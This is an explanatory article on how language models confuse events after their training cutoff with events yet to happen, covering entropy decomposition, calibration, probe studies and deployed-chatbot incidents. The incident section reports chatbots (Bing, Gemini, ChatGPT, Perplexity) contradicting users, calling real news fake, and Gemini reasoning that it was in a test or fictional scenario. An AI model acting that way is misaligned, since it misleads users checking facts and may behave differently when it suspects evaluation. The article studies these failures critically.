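# Knowledge cutoffs and the open future: whether language models can tell what they missed from what has not happened yet

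## Events a model has not seen and events that have not happened

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer gathers a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, and adjusts the program's numerical parameters until it predicts that writing well. The gathering has to stop before training can finish, so every model has a training cutoff, a date after which its data contain nothing. People use the model for months or years past that date and ask about events its data do not cover. Such an event may have happened since the cutoff, or it may not have happened yet. The person asking needs to know which, because a search will settle the question if the event has happened, but nobody has the answer if it has not.

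### Why a model has a cutoff and no clock

New text appears far faster than developers can rebuild their models. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, note that someone edits Wikipedia about every two seconds, while retraining a large model from scratch costs too much to do often. Adding new text to an existing model costs less, but Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, warn that this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge and skills as it learns new material. Major updates are therefore rare, and a model usually keeps its original cutoff until its developer releases a successor.

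A model cannot measure how much time has passed since its training data ended. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it processes the same prompt the same way on release day and two years later. It can get a date only from its input, where a product may insert one, or from patterns it learned from its training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that chat models asked for the year without being given one answered within a year of their cutoff, and that a year written into the prompt usually changed their answers.

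The usual remedy is for a product to connect the model to a separate search engine, so that it can send a query and read the results before it replies. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists web search among the tools that the model supports and gives its cutoff as 30 April 2026. With no tool attached, news from May 2026 onward can reach GPT-6 Astra only if somebody puts it into the prompt.

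### Four dates

What kind of question a user has asked depends on how four dates fall:

- The **stated cutoff** is the date that a developer gives for the end of the training data, such as 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra.
- The **effective cutoff** is the date after which a model's measured accuracy on facts falls to the level of guessing.
- The **present date** is the day on which the user asks.
- The **resolution date** is the day on which the outcome in question becomes settled.

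A model's stated and effective cutoffs often differ by more than a month. Cheng and colleagues, who introduced the idea of an effective cutoff, measured it somewhat differently. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and looked for the month whose text a model predicted best. For the open model RedPajama, that month was in 2019, although its developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from 2023. Such gaps arise because the web crawls that supply most training text contain many old pages, and because methods for removing near-duplicates are imperfect. Cheng and colleagues imagine a person who takes tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, when the tax law it learned dates from 2022.

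Pęzik and colleagues asked a large set of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the point at which the answers suddenly got worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the drop came in September 2023. They report that OpenAI's declared cutoff was July 2024, and that the model gave September 2021 when asked for its cutoff. The three dates span nearly three years, and the model's own answer is the furthest from the other two.

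A stated cutoff can mean more than one thing. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for each Claude model: a "training data cutoff", which describes the full range of the data, and an earlier or equal "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Opus 4.6 these are August 2025 and May 2025. Anthropic's public help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, gives only one date per model, and which of the two it gives varies. For Opus 4.6 it matches the end of the training data, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it matches the reliable date, five months before the end of the data. Since the help page gives the same date for both models, a reader would wrongly think their data end at the same time.

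### One championship in three different years

Suppose that in October 2026 a user asks GPT-6 Astra who won the women's singles at Wimbledon, the yearly tennis tournament in London. Depending on which year the user means, the final may have been played before the model's knowledge cutoff, played after it, or not played yet.

| Order of the dates | Case | Championship |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, cutoff, present | Inside the training data | 2025 |
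| Cutoff, resolution, present | Unseen event | 2026 |
| Cutoff, present, resolution | Open outcome | 2027 |

Iga Świątek won in July 2025, more than nine months before the training data ends. The data should contain many reports of her win, so a good reply is simply her name. A warning about the training cutoff would add nothing, and a refusal would withhold an answer the model can give.

The 2026 final took place on 11 July, ten weeks after the cutoff, so the training data cannot include a report of it. Linda Nosková beat Karolína Muchová 6-2, 5-7, 6-3, according to Mint's *Linda Noskova wins Wimbledon 2026* (2026). If the model has the present date, it can still infer that somebody has probably won, because the tournament takes place every summer and it is now October. Ideally, the model makes that inference and then searches for the result. Without a search tool, it should tell the user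 that the final has probably taken place and where to find the result. It should say "probably" because tournaments do not always go ahead as scheduled. The organisers cancelled Wimbledon in 2020 because of the pandemic, so a model with data up to 2019 would have been wrong to speak confidently of "the 2020 champion".

The 2027 tournament has not taken place, and a good reply says so. It can then reasonably offer a forecast or decline to make one, depending on what the user wants. Any forecast should be modest. By Mint's count, Nosková was the tenth different women's champion in as many years, so predicting that the current champion will win again has worked poorly. Searching for form, injuries and betting odds can improve the forecast, but it cannot reveal the winner.

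A question about an event that has not happened can become a question about one the model has not seen, without any change inside the model. Suppose someone asked Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026 who that summer's champion would be. The champion had not been decided, so the right reply was "nobody knows yet". By October the champion had been decided but the model had not seen the result, so the right reply was "look it up".

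The cutoff is also less sharp than it looks in the table. Opus 4.6 has reliable knowledge up to May 2025 and some data up to August, and Świątek's win falls between the two. The data may include a few reports of the final or a few hundred. If the model recalls a winner from that period, it should check the name with a search if it can. Otherwise, it should give the name and add that its data from those months is sparse.

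### Words for not knowing

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, which fit the Wimbledon example fairly well. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice) comes from chance, and no information available now would remove it. A model's uncertainty about the 2026 champion is epistemic, because a newspaper report would resolve it. Much of its uncertainty about the 2027 champion is aleatoric, but some is epistemic, such as not knowing which players are injured.

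Research on language models has mostly dealt with epistemic uncertainty. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) define epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in much these terms, but their examples of the aleatoric kind are ambiguous questions and conflicting labels, and they do not mention the future. They test on questions with clear-cut answers so that they can treat aleatoric uncertainty as negligible. When a question lies beyond a system's knowledge, they suggest that it might fetch documents, think for longer, pass the question to a larger model, or decline to answer. The two Wimbledon cases need separate handling because these options work differently for each. Fetching documents can show that Nosková won in 2026, but thinking for longer cannot if the training data lack the result, and a larger model with the same cutoff would lack it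 too. None of the options can identify the 2027 winner, although thinking for longer might improve a forecast.

Three more terms describe a model's output. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. If a forecaster gives one player in each of a hundred tournaments a 20 percent chance of winning, about twenty of those players should win if the forecaster is well calibrated. Calibration therefore can't be judged from a single reply. Abstention means declining to give a substantive answer. A cutoff disclaimer is a reply that attributes uncertainty to the end of the training data or the lack of live access. Anthropic's help page contains an official version, a warning that its models may be unaware of events after their cutoffs.

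A reply can contain an abstention or a cutoff disclaimer without the other. "The 2027 final has not been played, so I won't guess" is a good reply that abstains without a disclaimer. "My data end in April 2026, but the final was due in July, so let me search" has a disclaimer and goes on to an answer. The reason given has to fit the case. A model that cites its training data as the reason it can't name the 2027 champion is right to abstain but gives the wrong reason.

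### Cases that do not fit neatly

A model can infer a good deal about dates after its cutoff from schedules. Pęzik and colleagues excluded questions such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 from their benchmark because they were trivial to answer. The calendar also gives the rough date of the Wimbledon final, but not the winner. Unscheduled events are harder because a model cannot infer them from a calendar. The benchmark includes a question about who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 (Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare). If a user mentions the shooting to a model with earlier data, a good reply is that the model has no record of it and that it may have happened after the data ends, because the absence of a later event from the data is only weak evidence that it did not happen.

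A total solar eclipse will cross southern Spain and North Africa on 2 August 2027. Astronomers worked out its path and timing long ago, so a model can state them as confidently as the date of a past eclipse. In the terms above, the resolution date came well before the event. Whether clouds will hide the eclipse from a given beach is still open, so the answer to a single question about that afternoon can be only partly settled. A rule that made a model hedge about everything after today would make it needlessly uncertain about the eclipse's path and timing.

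Some outcomes are already settled but cannot yet be found by searching, such as a tossed coin covered by a hand, ballots that officials have collected but not counted, or a company's unreported profit for a quarter that has ended. These are neither unseen events in the sense used here, because a search could not find them, nor open outcomes. A good reply would give the odds, as for a future event, but also explain that the answer already exists and, if possible, when it will come out. For the coin, the reply could be that it has landed, that heads and tails are equally likely, and that the user will find out by lifting their hand.

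A question that mentions no date and does not seem to be about news can still depend on an event the model has not seen. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The model answered from older, laxer American thresholds and expressed no doubt. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, after the model's data likely ended in October 2023, according to the benchmark. A good reply would give the rule with its date and say that such rules change. To do this, the model has to notice that the answer depends on time. Access to search does not solve the problem by itself, because the model must first decide to search.

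### What goes wrong when the cases are confused

A model may treat an event it has not seen as one that has not happened, or could not have. For example, when a user mentions Nosková's title, the model may contradict the better-informed user by replying that Wimbledon 2026 is still to come or that the user must be mistaken. This does little harm with a tennis score, since most people will trust the newspaper. It matters more when someone is using the model to check whether a report is true, because they may take a confident denial as evidence that a real event did not happen.

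A model can treat an event that has not happened as one it has not seen. Asked who won a 2027 tournament that has not yet been played, it may reply that its data end in April 2026 and recommend the tournament's website. The statement about its data is accurate, but the recommendation implies that there is already a winner to look up. This error is easy to miss because the reply looks modest, and a reader who checks only whether the model named a winner may well count it as a success.

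A model may state an open outcome as fact. For example, it may name a 2027 Wimbledon champion before the tournament has been played, most likely a favourite or the last winner in its data. Users can catch that error by checking the date. With a court case or a drug trial, they may not know whether a decision is out, and nothing in the reply reveals the error.

Invented answers about unseen events do similar harm, and they are not rare. Pęzik and colleagues told each model they tested to write "I don't know" when it did not know the answer. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 percent of questions about events after its measured cutoff, and its answers averaged 0.19 out of 2. xAI's Grok-4 declined 77 percent of such questions. All those events had already happened, so declining was reasonable when a model did not know the answer, and the figures cannot show whether either model would have distinguished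 an unseen event from an outcome that was still open.

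## Why the two cases can look alike to a model without a clock

Suppose two evenly matched tennis players, A and B, are due to meet some months after a model's training cutoff. Based only on its training data, the model should give A a 50 percent chance of winning, whether the match finished last week or will be played next month. A user who reads "50 percent" therefore cannot tell whether to look up the result or wait for the match.

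### Splitting uncertainty in two

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H and counted in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, an outcome that the forecaster already knows has 0, and a match in which one player has a 90 percent chance has about 0.47. Researchers often split entropy into an epistemic and an aleatoric part. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, give the standard formula, which they take from Depeweg and colleagues. For a single question it reads:

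H(Y) = I(Y; θ) + E[H(Y | θ)]

- Y is the outcome, here whether A or B wins.
- θ (theta) is one candidate account of what produces the outcome. In machine learning it is usually one setting of a model's parameters. Several candidates may fit the training data, and each has a weight for how plausible it is.
- H(Y) is the entropy of the overall prediction, averaged over all the candidates. This is the total uncertainty.
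- H(Y | θ) is the entropy left for somebody who knows that one particular candidate is right. E[ ] averages this over the candidates by weight, and the result is the aleatoric part.
- I(Y; θ) is the mutual information between outcome and candidate, meaning the average drop in entropy from learning which candidate is right. This is the epistemic part.

Suppose the data make it equally plausible that A beats B 90 percent of the time and that B beats A 90 percent of the time. The overall prediction is then 50 percent, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Under either hypothesis alone, the uncertainty would be 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. Learning who is stronger would remove the epistemic part, but the outcome of the match would still be uncertain.

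The formula works only after someone decides what θ may contain, and for a dated event that decision determines whether the uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric. If θ may include the result of a match that is over, each candidate value of θ fixes the winner, so the whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic. If θ covers only the players' form and fitness at the cutoff, and they were evenly matched, the whole bit is aleatoric, whether the match was played last week or will be played next month.

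### The label depends on which information counts

Statisticians have long made this point in general terms. In their widely used survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) warn that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are not absolute categories, and that a change of context can turn one into the other. They cite the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who hold that the terms are unambiguous only within a stated model.

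Forecasters handle this by specifying an information set, which is everything a forecast may draw on. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that when a forecast makes the best use of its information, adding information improves its average score unless the forecast stays the same. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) expresses the limit on prediction as the mutual information between the outcome and the information set, so the limit is always relative to a declared set.

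For the match between A and B, the uncertainty left under three information sets is:

| Information set | Match over last week | Match next month |
|---|---|---|
| Text from before the cutoff | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Everything published by today | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Everything published by the day after next month's match | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A model without search is in the top row, where the columns are identical. The columns differ only in the middle row, and a model needs today's news, or at least today's date, to use that row. The table applies when newspapers print the result and no later news, such as an injury, favours one player.

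*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small construction that fits the top row well, although it contains no dates. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. The learner must predict the label in another region, where it equals a hidden bit that has no effect on the first region. The mutual information stays at 1 bit however many training examples the learner collects, but one observation from the second region brings it to 0. Similarly, a model could learn who won last week from one match report, but not from any amount of writing from before the cutoff.

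Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the kind of data one can gather. He divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data reduces and a part that only data from a different source reduces. Uncertainty about an unseen event belongs to the second part. Textbooks commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more training data would remove, and by that definition uncertainty about the result of last week's match would count as pure chance.

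### Why calibration cannot separate them

A model can be calibrated without distinguishing events it missed from events that have not happened yet. Calibration means that its stated probabilities match how often events occur. Suppose a model gives the first-named player a 50 percent chance in a thousand evenly matched games that ended after its cutoff and in a thousand that are still to come. About half of those players won the finished games and about half will win the others, so the model is calibrated on both groups. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) states the general rule that a prediction is calibrated if and only if it is the expected outcome given some information set. Because any information set will do, calibration cannot show whether the model used stale information or the best available.

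The Brier score also measures how close each forecast came to the outcome. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so lower is better. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 whether the player wins or loses, since (0.5 − 1)² = (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. Its expected score is therefore the same for a game that is over and a game still to come. If the model can search, it finds the result of the finished game, moves to 100 or 0 percent and scores 0. For the future game it finds nothing that favours either side and stays at 50 percent, so its expected score stays at 0.25.

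*Calibeating* (2022) gives an example of what calibration misses. It rains on odd days only. One forecaster says 100 percent on odd days and 0 percent on even days, while another says 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The first forecaster's score shows that the rain was predictable. Someone who saw only the second forecaster's 0.25 could not tell whether the rain was unpredictable or the forecaster had missed the pattern.

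Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a question about who won the US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula on 4 September 2025. A model with no record of the match can guess the winner half the time, and they treat such questions as noise in their benchmark.

A model could in principle also report how far the true probability might lie from its stated one. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) ask for this in *Experts Don't Cheat*. Their example is a predictor that gives a 50 percent chance of heads, either because it has learned that the coin is fair or because it cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that nobody can observe samples from a distribution over probabilities, so ordinary training on outcomes cannot teach a model to report this quantity faithfully. Johnson and colleagues get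 around this by training on pairs of independent answers to the same question and letting the model see one answer while it predicts the other. Seeing one toss of a fair coin does not help predict the next, but if the coin has either two heads or two tails, one toss reveals the other. The size of the improvement measures the model's uncertainty about the true probability.

This remedy is hard to apply to dated events, because a final takes place only once. Two reporters who answer after the final will name the same winner, so pairs of answers collected later would make every match look knowable. The pairs would mark next month's match as open only if people answered today, so the data would depend on the date of collection.

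Stricter calibration tests have the same gap. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) defines "epistemic calibration" for models that report a spread around each probability. It groups forecasts by both mean and spread, and the forecasts in each group must come true at the rate given by their mean. Suppose a model gives every player a 50% chance of winning, with a wide spread for finished games and a narrow one for future games. It would pass, because half the players win in each group, and so would a model that wrongly reversed the spreads.

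### A worked example without a date

A model also needs to estimate whether the event is over. In a made-up example, a model has no date in its prompt and treats the time since its cutoff as equally likely to be anything from 4 to 24 months. One evenly matched game was due 9 months after the cutoff and another 20 months after. Under that assumption, the first game has a 75 percent chance of being over, because 15 of the 20 months in the range come after its due date. The second has a 20 percent chance, because 4 of the 20 months do.

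A search takes the Brier score from 0.25 to 0 if the game is over and changes nothing otherwise. The expected gain is therefore the probability that the game is over, times 0.25:

| Game due after the cutoff | Chance it is over | Expected score without search | Expected score with search | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 75% | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 20 months | 20% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

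The calculation follows *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024), which measures uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, and the value of new data as the expected fall in that loss. For squared error, the uncertainty is the variance, which for a yes-or-no event with probability p is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an evenly matched game and 0.16 for a game with an 80 percent favourite, so searching for the result of the lopsided game is worth less on this measure.

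Suppose a search takes time and money equivalent to 0.1 of gain. The model should then search for the 9-month game and skip the 20-month one. Each choice is the best on average, but each is wrong for some users. Someone who asks about the earlier game in month 6 waits for a search that finds no result. Someone who asks about the later game in month 22 gets a coin-flip answer, although the game was played two months earlier. If the prompt included the present date and games kept to their schedule, the model could calculate whether the gain is 0.25 or 0.

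The 75 percent forecast is calibrated if the model's users ask evenly across those months. But on any given day the game is either over or not, and the model gives the same forecast every day. It is like a forecaster who gives a 50 percent chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains on half the days. With a calendar, the model could tell whether the date of the game had passed.

These figures are reliable only if the assumed delay is accurate. A model that assumed that the present was its own cutoff would give both games a zero chance of being over. It would predict that a search would find nothing and tell the user that neither game has been played yet. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that chat models without a date name a year close to their cutoff, so this error could happen in practice.

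The user's wording can help. If people ask "who won?" nine times as often after a game as before it, that question raises the chance that the 20-month game is over from 20 to about 69 percent, and the gain from searching from 0.05 to about 0.17. However, a model that relied on tense in this way would be easy to mislead, since a user may be wrong about whether the game has taken place.

### A larger model as a stand-in for what is knowable

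Testing whether a model separates the two kinds of uncertainty requires labels that show which kind is present in each case. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger model to produce them. The models it studies, such as Meta's LLaMA, are old now, but the design is still instructive.

In one study, researchers gave the same text to a small and a large model of one family and compared how uncertain each was about the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Where the small model was uncertain and the large one nearly certain, the answer was evidently learnable, so they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. They put tokens in a second class where both models were uncertain. The name of a physicist's doctoral supervisor tends to be labelled epistemic. The word after "Sweden has beautiful" belongs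 in the second class because many words fit and a larger model cannot narrow them to one.

They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the small model's internal activations, to predict the label without access to the large model. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random token of one class above a random token of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the small model and the 65-billion one as the large, the probe scored 0.93 on Wikipedia text, compared with 0.54 for the best rule based on the small model's entropy alone. Without retraining, the probe scored 0.79 on code and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums.

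A second method needed no large model for training. It put a candidate answer into the prompt and measured how readily the small model copied it. The idea was that a model relies more on a hint when there is a fact to be learned. The method reached about 0.7 with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA but failed on the Pythia models, which Ahdritz and colleagues found prone to repeating text whether or not there was a fact to be learned.

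The high scores come from an easier version of the task, in which Ahdritz and colleagues balanced the two classes and left out tokens on which the large model was only moderately certain. When they put those tokens back, accuracy for the same pair of models fell from the high 80s to about 75 percent. They also say that the probes still miss too many cases on realistic, unbalanced text. The large model also has gaps in its knowledge, so some learnable facts end up in the wrong class.

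Dated events pose a further problem. The large model shares the small one's training data, so both would be uncertain about last week's result, and the method would classify it as an outcome nobody can know.

A model with a later cutoff might be better at telling the two cases apart. Suppose one model's data end in April 2025 and another's end in April 2026, and both are asked about the 2025 and 2027 Wimbledon finals. The later model should be confident about 2025 and uncertain about 2027, which gives the right labels for a question asked in the spring of 2026. This method could be used to mark a test, but a dated newspaper archive would produce fewer errors, because little-reported events from the later model's last months would look open when they were settled.

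A later-cutoff model's answers are much less promising as training data for a probe on the earlier model. Ahdritz and colleagues insisted on text that the large model had not seen, reasoning that if it had memorised the text, nobody could predict its confidence without knowing what was in its training set. But a later-cutoff model is useful here because it recalls new events. Whether it can recall a result depends on its cutoff date, which the earlier model's activations do not contain. A probe might still learn something from schedules, such as that finals due within a year of the earlier cutoff count as settled. It would then have learned a fixed gap between two cutoffs, while the line between unseen and open moves every day. By October 2026 the probe would wrongly treat that summer's final as open, because the later model had also missed it.

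### Whether the split is worth keeping

Some researchers think the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty does more harm than good. Kirchhof and colleagues show that its definitions contradict each other. For example, a learner might have narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining candidates, but close to zero if it means the number of candidates left. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite a study of twelve estimation methods by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which the supposedly separate epistemic and aleatoric estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two estimates gave almost the same information.

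The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is even looser for chatbots. Before a chatbot asks a follow-up question or fetches a document, its uncertainty can be called irreducible given the conversation so far, or reducible because the chatbot could still get more information. Kirchhof and colleagues, following Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, hold that the label only communicates which uncertainty the modeller means to reduce. They recommend starting from the task and the sources of uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the split with the decision-based calculation used above.

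Much of this is right, and it counts against using an "epistemic" score to tell an unseen event from an open one. A model still needs to tell them apart, because the right next action differs. According to *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026), supplying the missing fact makes an epistemic question answerable, while no tool call can resolve an aleatoric one.

*Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) contains two sets of instructions that show how much a model's task depends on the date. One gives the model the current date, tells it that the event has already occurred or is under way, and asks it to search for and verify the details. The other gives an earlier date, tells the model that the event has not yet occurred and that no correct answer is online, and asks for a prediction. Both require research, but the purpose of the research and the point at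 which it is finished differ.

The critics' own proposals allow for this distinction. A developer can drop the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" and ask whether a record that settles the question is available today. For most events, that has a definite answer once the date is known. Young objects to systems that report a single epistemic number because it merges two recommendations, to collect more data and to collect different data. Similarly, a chatbot asked about a match could recommend looking up the result now or asking again after the match, and a 50 percent estimate alone is consistent with either.

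## What deployed chatbots have done and what developers tell them to do

Users have caught chatbots making two of the errors described earlier. Some said that a past event had not happened yet, and others dismissed true reports of a past event as false. In several cases, the chatbot had the correct date in its context.

### A film that had been out for two months

In February 2023, shortly after Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, a Reddit user asked it where *Avatar* was showing. Simon Willison, a software developer, reproduced the exchange on his blog. The bot first took the question to be about the 2009 film. When the user said they meant the sequel, *The Way of Water*, it replied that the film was not out yet and was due on 16 December 2022. When the user asked for the current date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023.

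By those dates, the film had been out for about two months, but the bot compared them incorrectly: "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022" (Fortune, 2023). When the user objected, the bot still maintained that the film wasn't out, but now insisted that it was 2022 and that the user's phone must be faulty or wrongly set.

In this exchange, Bing treated an event it had not seen as one that had not happened yet. The person whose tweet spread the exchange later posted a screenshot of Bing apologising and said that the error was gone, according to Business Today's *Microsoft's new Bing powered by ChatGPT hates admitting its mistakes* (2023). The article also warns that the whole exchange could be fake, as any screenshot could be, but another Reddit user who asked the same question reported that Bing told them they had travelled in time. Microsoft later limited how people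 could use the bot after this and other odd replies, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses*.

### Gemini and the year 2025

Most of the later reports involve Google's Gemini models. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, a programmer describes working on a script in AI Studio, Google's site for developers to try out its models. The script's output contained dates from 2025. In its reasoning, the text it writes before an answer, Gemini 2.5 attributed these dates to a fault in the user's clock. When the programmer told it that the date was 3 April 2025, it listed a typing error as the most likely explanation in its reasoning. It then replied that the date was 3 April 2024, citing an "internal system clock" that it does not have. It probably took the day and month from the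 conversation and only the year from its training.

The mistake can waste a lot of a programmer's time. Another user in the thread describes asking for help with a fault in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on a network. The model kept blaming a wrong date on the machine, so the user went looking for a clock problem that did not exist.

One reply in the thread explains that models in AI Studio have no tools unless the user switches some on, whereas Google's consumer Gemini site gives them search and other tools. Another user objects that the AI Studio version had given the right date days earlier. If so, Google had been supplying the date and then stopped, but nobody in the thread could check.

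In September 2025 Willison asked Nano Banana, Google's image model, for the key events of December 2024, and it replied that December 2024 was in the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues quote his post as an example of a model refusing too much because it misjudges its own cutoff. Google's documentation put that cutoff at June 2025, after the events Willison asked about. An effective cutoff earlier than the stated one could explain why the model knew little about that month, but not why it said the month had yet to come. To say that, the model must also have placed the present before December 2024.

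The best-known case came two months later, when Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with early access to Gemini 3, could not persuade it that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account at length. He showed the model news articles, images and Wikipedia entries, and it called them all fakes, citing small details in search-result thumbnails as signs of AI generation. Then he noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. With search on, the model accepted the date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's pre-training data ran only through 2024.

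In Karpathy's case, the model repeatedly dismissed as false an event that was missing from its training data. Its replies were reasonable given its one wrong premise, that the year was 2024. If that were true, an encyclopedia entry about 2025 would have to be a forgery, and any further entries would be forgeries too. Karpathy suspected that he had an earlier version of the model with an out-of-date system prompt, the block of text that a product places ahead of the user's first message. His account is therefore weak evidence about the version that Google released.

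Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked the released version of Gemini 3 Pro to edit an issue and reported the result in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025). The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. In the summary of its reasoning that Google shows to users, the model still treated that date as part of a fictional scenario, and GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as something it could not verify. The edits gave no hint of this, so someone who read only the answer would have had no reason to suspect an error.

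In February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro still had this problem when it was given both the date and search results. Asked who led the US Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth, although its reasoning had called the news snippets from 2026 a sign of "alternate reality or satire". In another query, it concluded that the search results were simulated and that it was being tested, and it treated the date in the prompt as further evidence. According to the post, the final answers were nearly always reasonable but took extra time and computation.

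One query in that post nearly led to the third error, an open outcome stated as fact. The user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far. The model's reasoning included a guess that the user might want a forecast presented as current news, and a plan for an answer based partly on scheduled events. An answer that followed this plan without marking which events were only scheduled could lead a reader to mistake a prediction for a report.

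There are several explanations for Gemini's behaviour, but little evidence for any of them. Blair suspects that Google trained the model too heavily on test-like tasks, so that it came to treat every situation as a test. A commenter on the February post wonders whether training against prompt injection, in which a web page or document carries hidden instructions to the model, made it treat surprising text in general as suspect. Only Google could check either idea against the training record.

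### Two chatbots deny a capture

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Shortly before nine that morning, New York time, the magazine Wired asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about it, along with the search service Perplexity. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes Wired's description of the test. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and denied both the invasion and the capture. Perplexity replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that such claims probably came from misinformation. Claude and Gemini answered correctly, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

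In both failures, a chatbot denied an event it had not seen, and here the error could mislead someone who was only checking whether the news was true. Perplexity's reply said that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", and CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) calls the reply technically accurate for that reason. This seems too generous, because the reply attached that date only to its statement about who was president, not to its denial of the invasion.

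Wired attributed the errors to the training cutoff, which was September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT, and called them expected behaviour. The Tow Center, a research group at Columbia University, published a rebuttal in CJR, a journalism review. When its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff alone cannot account for the first answer. The Tow Center blames the automated system that decides, for each query, whether to search.

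That seems right but incomplete. The correct answers from Claude and Gemini on the first morning support it, since they suggest that a search would have found the news. But asking one question on two days cannot show whether the system's answers vary at random, depend on how widely the press has covered a story, or changed because OpenAI adjusted the system. Perplexity gave a different reason for its own error. A spokesman told Wired that the service had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computation on the answer.

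### What the incidents can support

| Date | Product | Correct date available | Search | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Bing chatbot | Yes, the bot gave it | Part of a search engine | Unseen event called future |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 in AI Studio | Yes, from the user | Off by default | Present date called future |
| September 2025 | Nano Banana | Not reported | Not reported | Event inside the stated data called future |
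| November 2025 | Gemini 3, Karpathy | Yes, from the user | Off, then on | Unseen events called false |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, Blair | Yes, in the system prompt | Not reported | Unseen events called fiction, in the reasoning only |
| January 2026 | ChatGPT | Not reported | Available, apparently unused | Unseen event called false |
| January 2026 | Perplexity | Not reported | Available, use unclear | Unseen event called false |
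| February 2026 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Yes, in the prompt | Used | Unseen events called simulated, in the reasoning only |

These reports show that the error occurs in real products from several companies, and that having the correct date does not rule it out. They don't show how often it happens, because people post conversations in which a chatbot accuses them of faking Wikipedia but rarely post those in which it gets the year right. Wired's test has a known number of trials, but it covers only four products and one question.

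They also cannot establish the cause, because someone outside the company usually cannot see the full prompt, the rules for when to search, or which version of the model answered. All of these can change from week to week.

The table includes no case of a chatbot stating as fact an outcome that was still undecided. This is poor evidence that chatbots seldom make this error, because users are far less likely to notice it than a wrong year.

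### Dates and instructions in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what day it is. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's website and mobile apps give Claude the current date at the start of every conversation. Updates to those prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model, so a business that builds on the API should supply the date itself. Meta's Llama 3 also takes the current date in its system prompt, as van Adrichem and colleagues note. In their experiments, putting a year in the prompt changed the year a model stated far more readily than the year its verb tenses implied. This may partly explain why Bing's bot could give the right date and then reason as if it were wrong.

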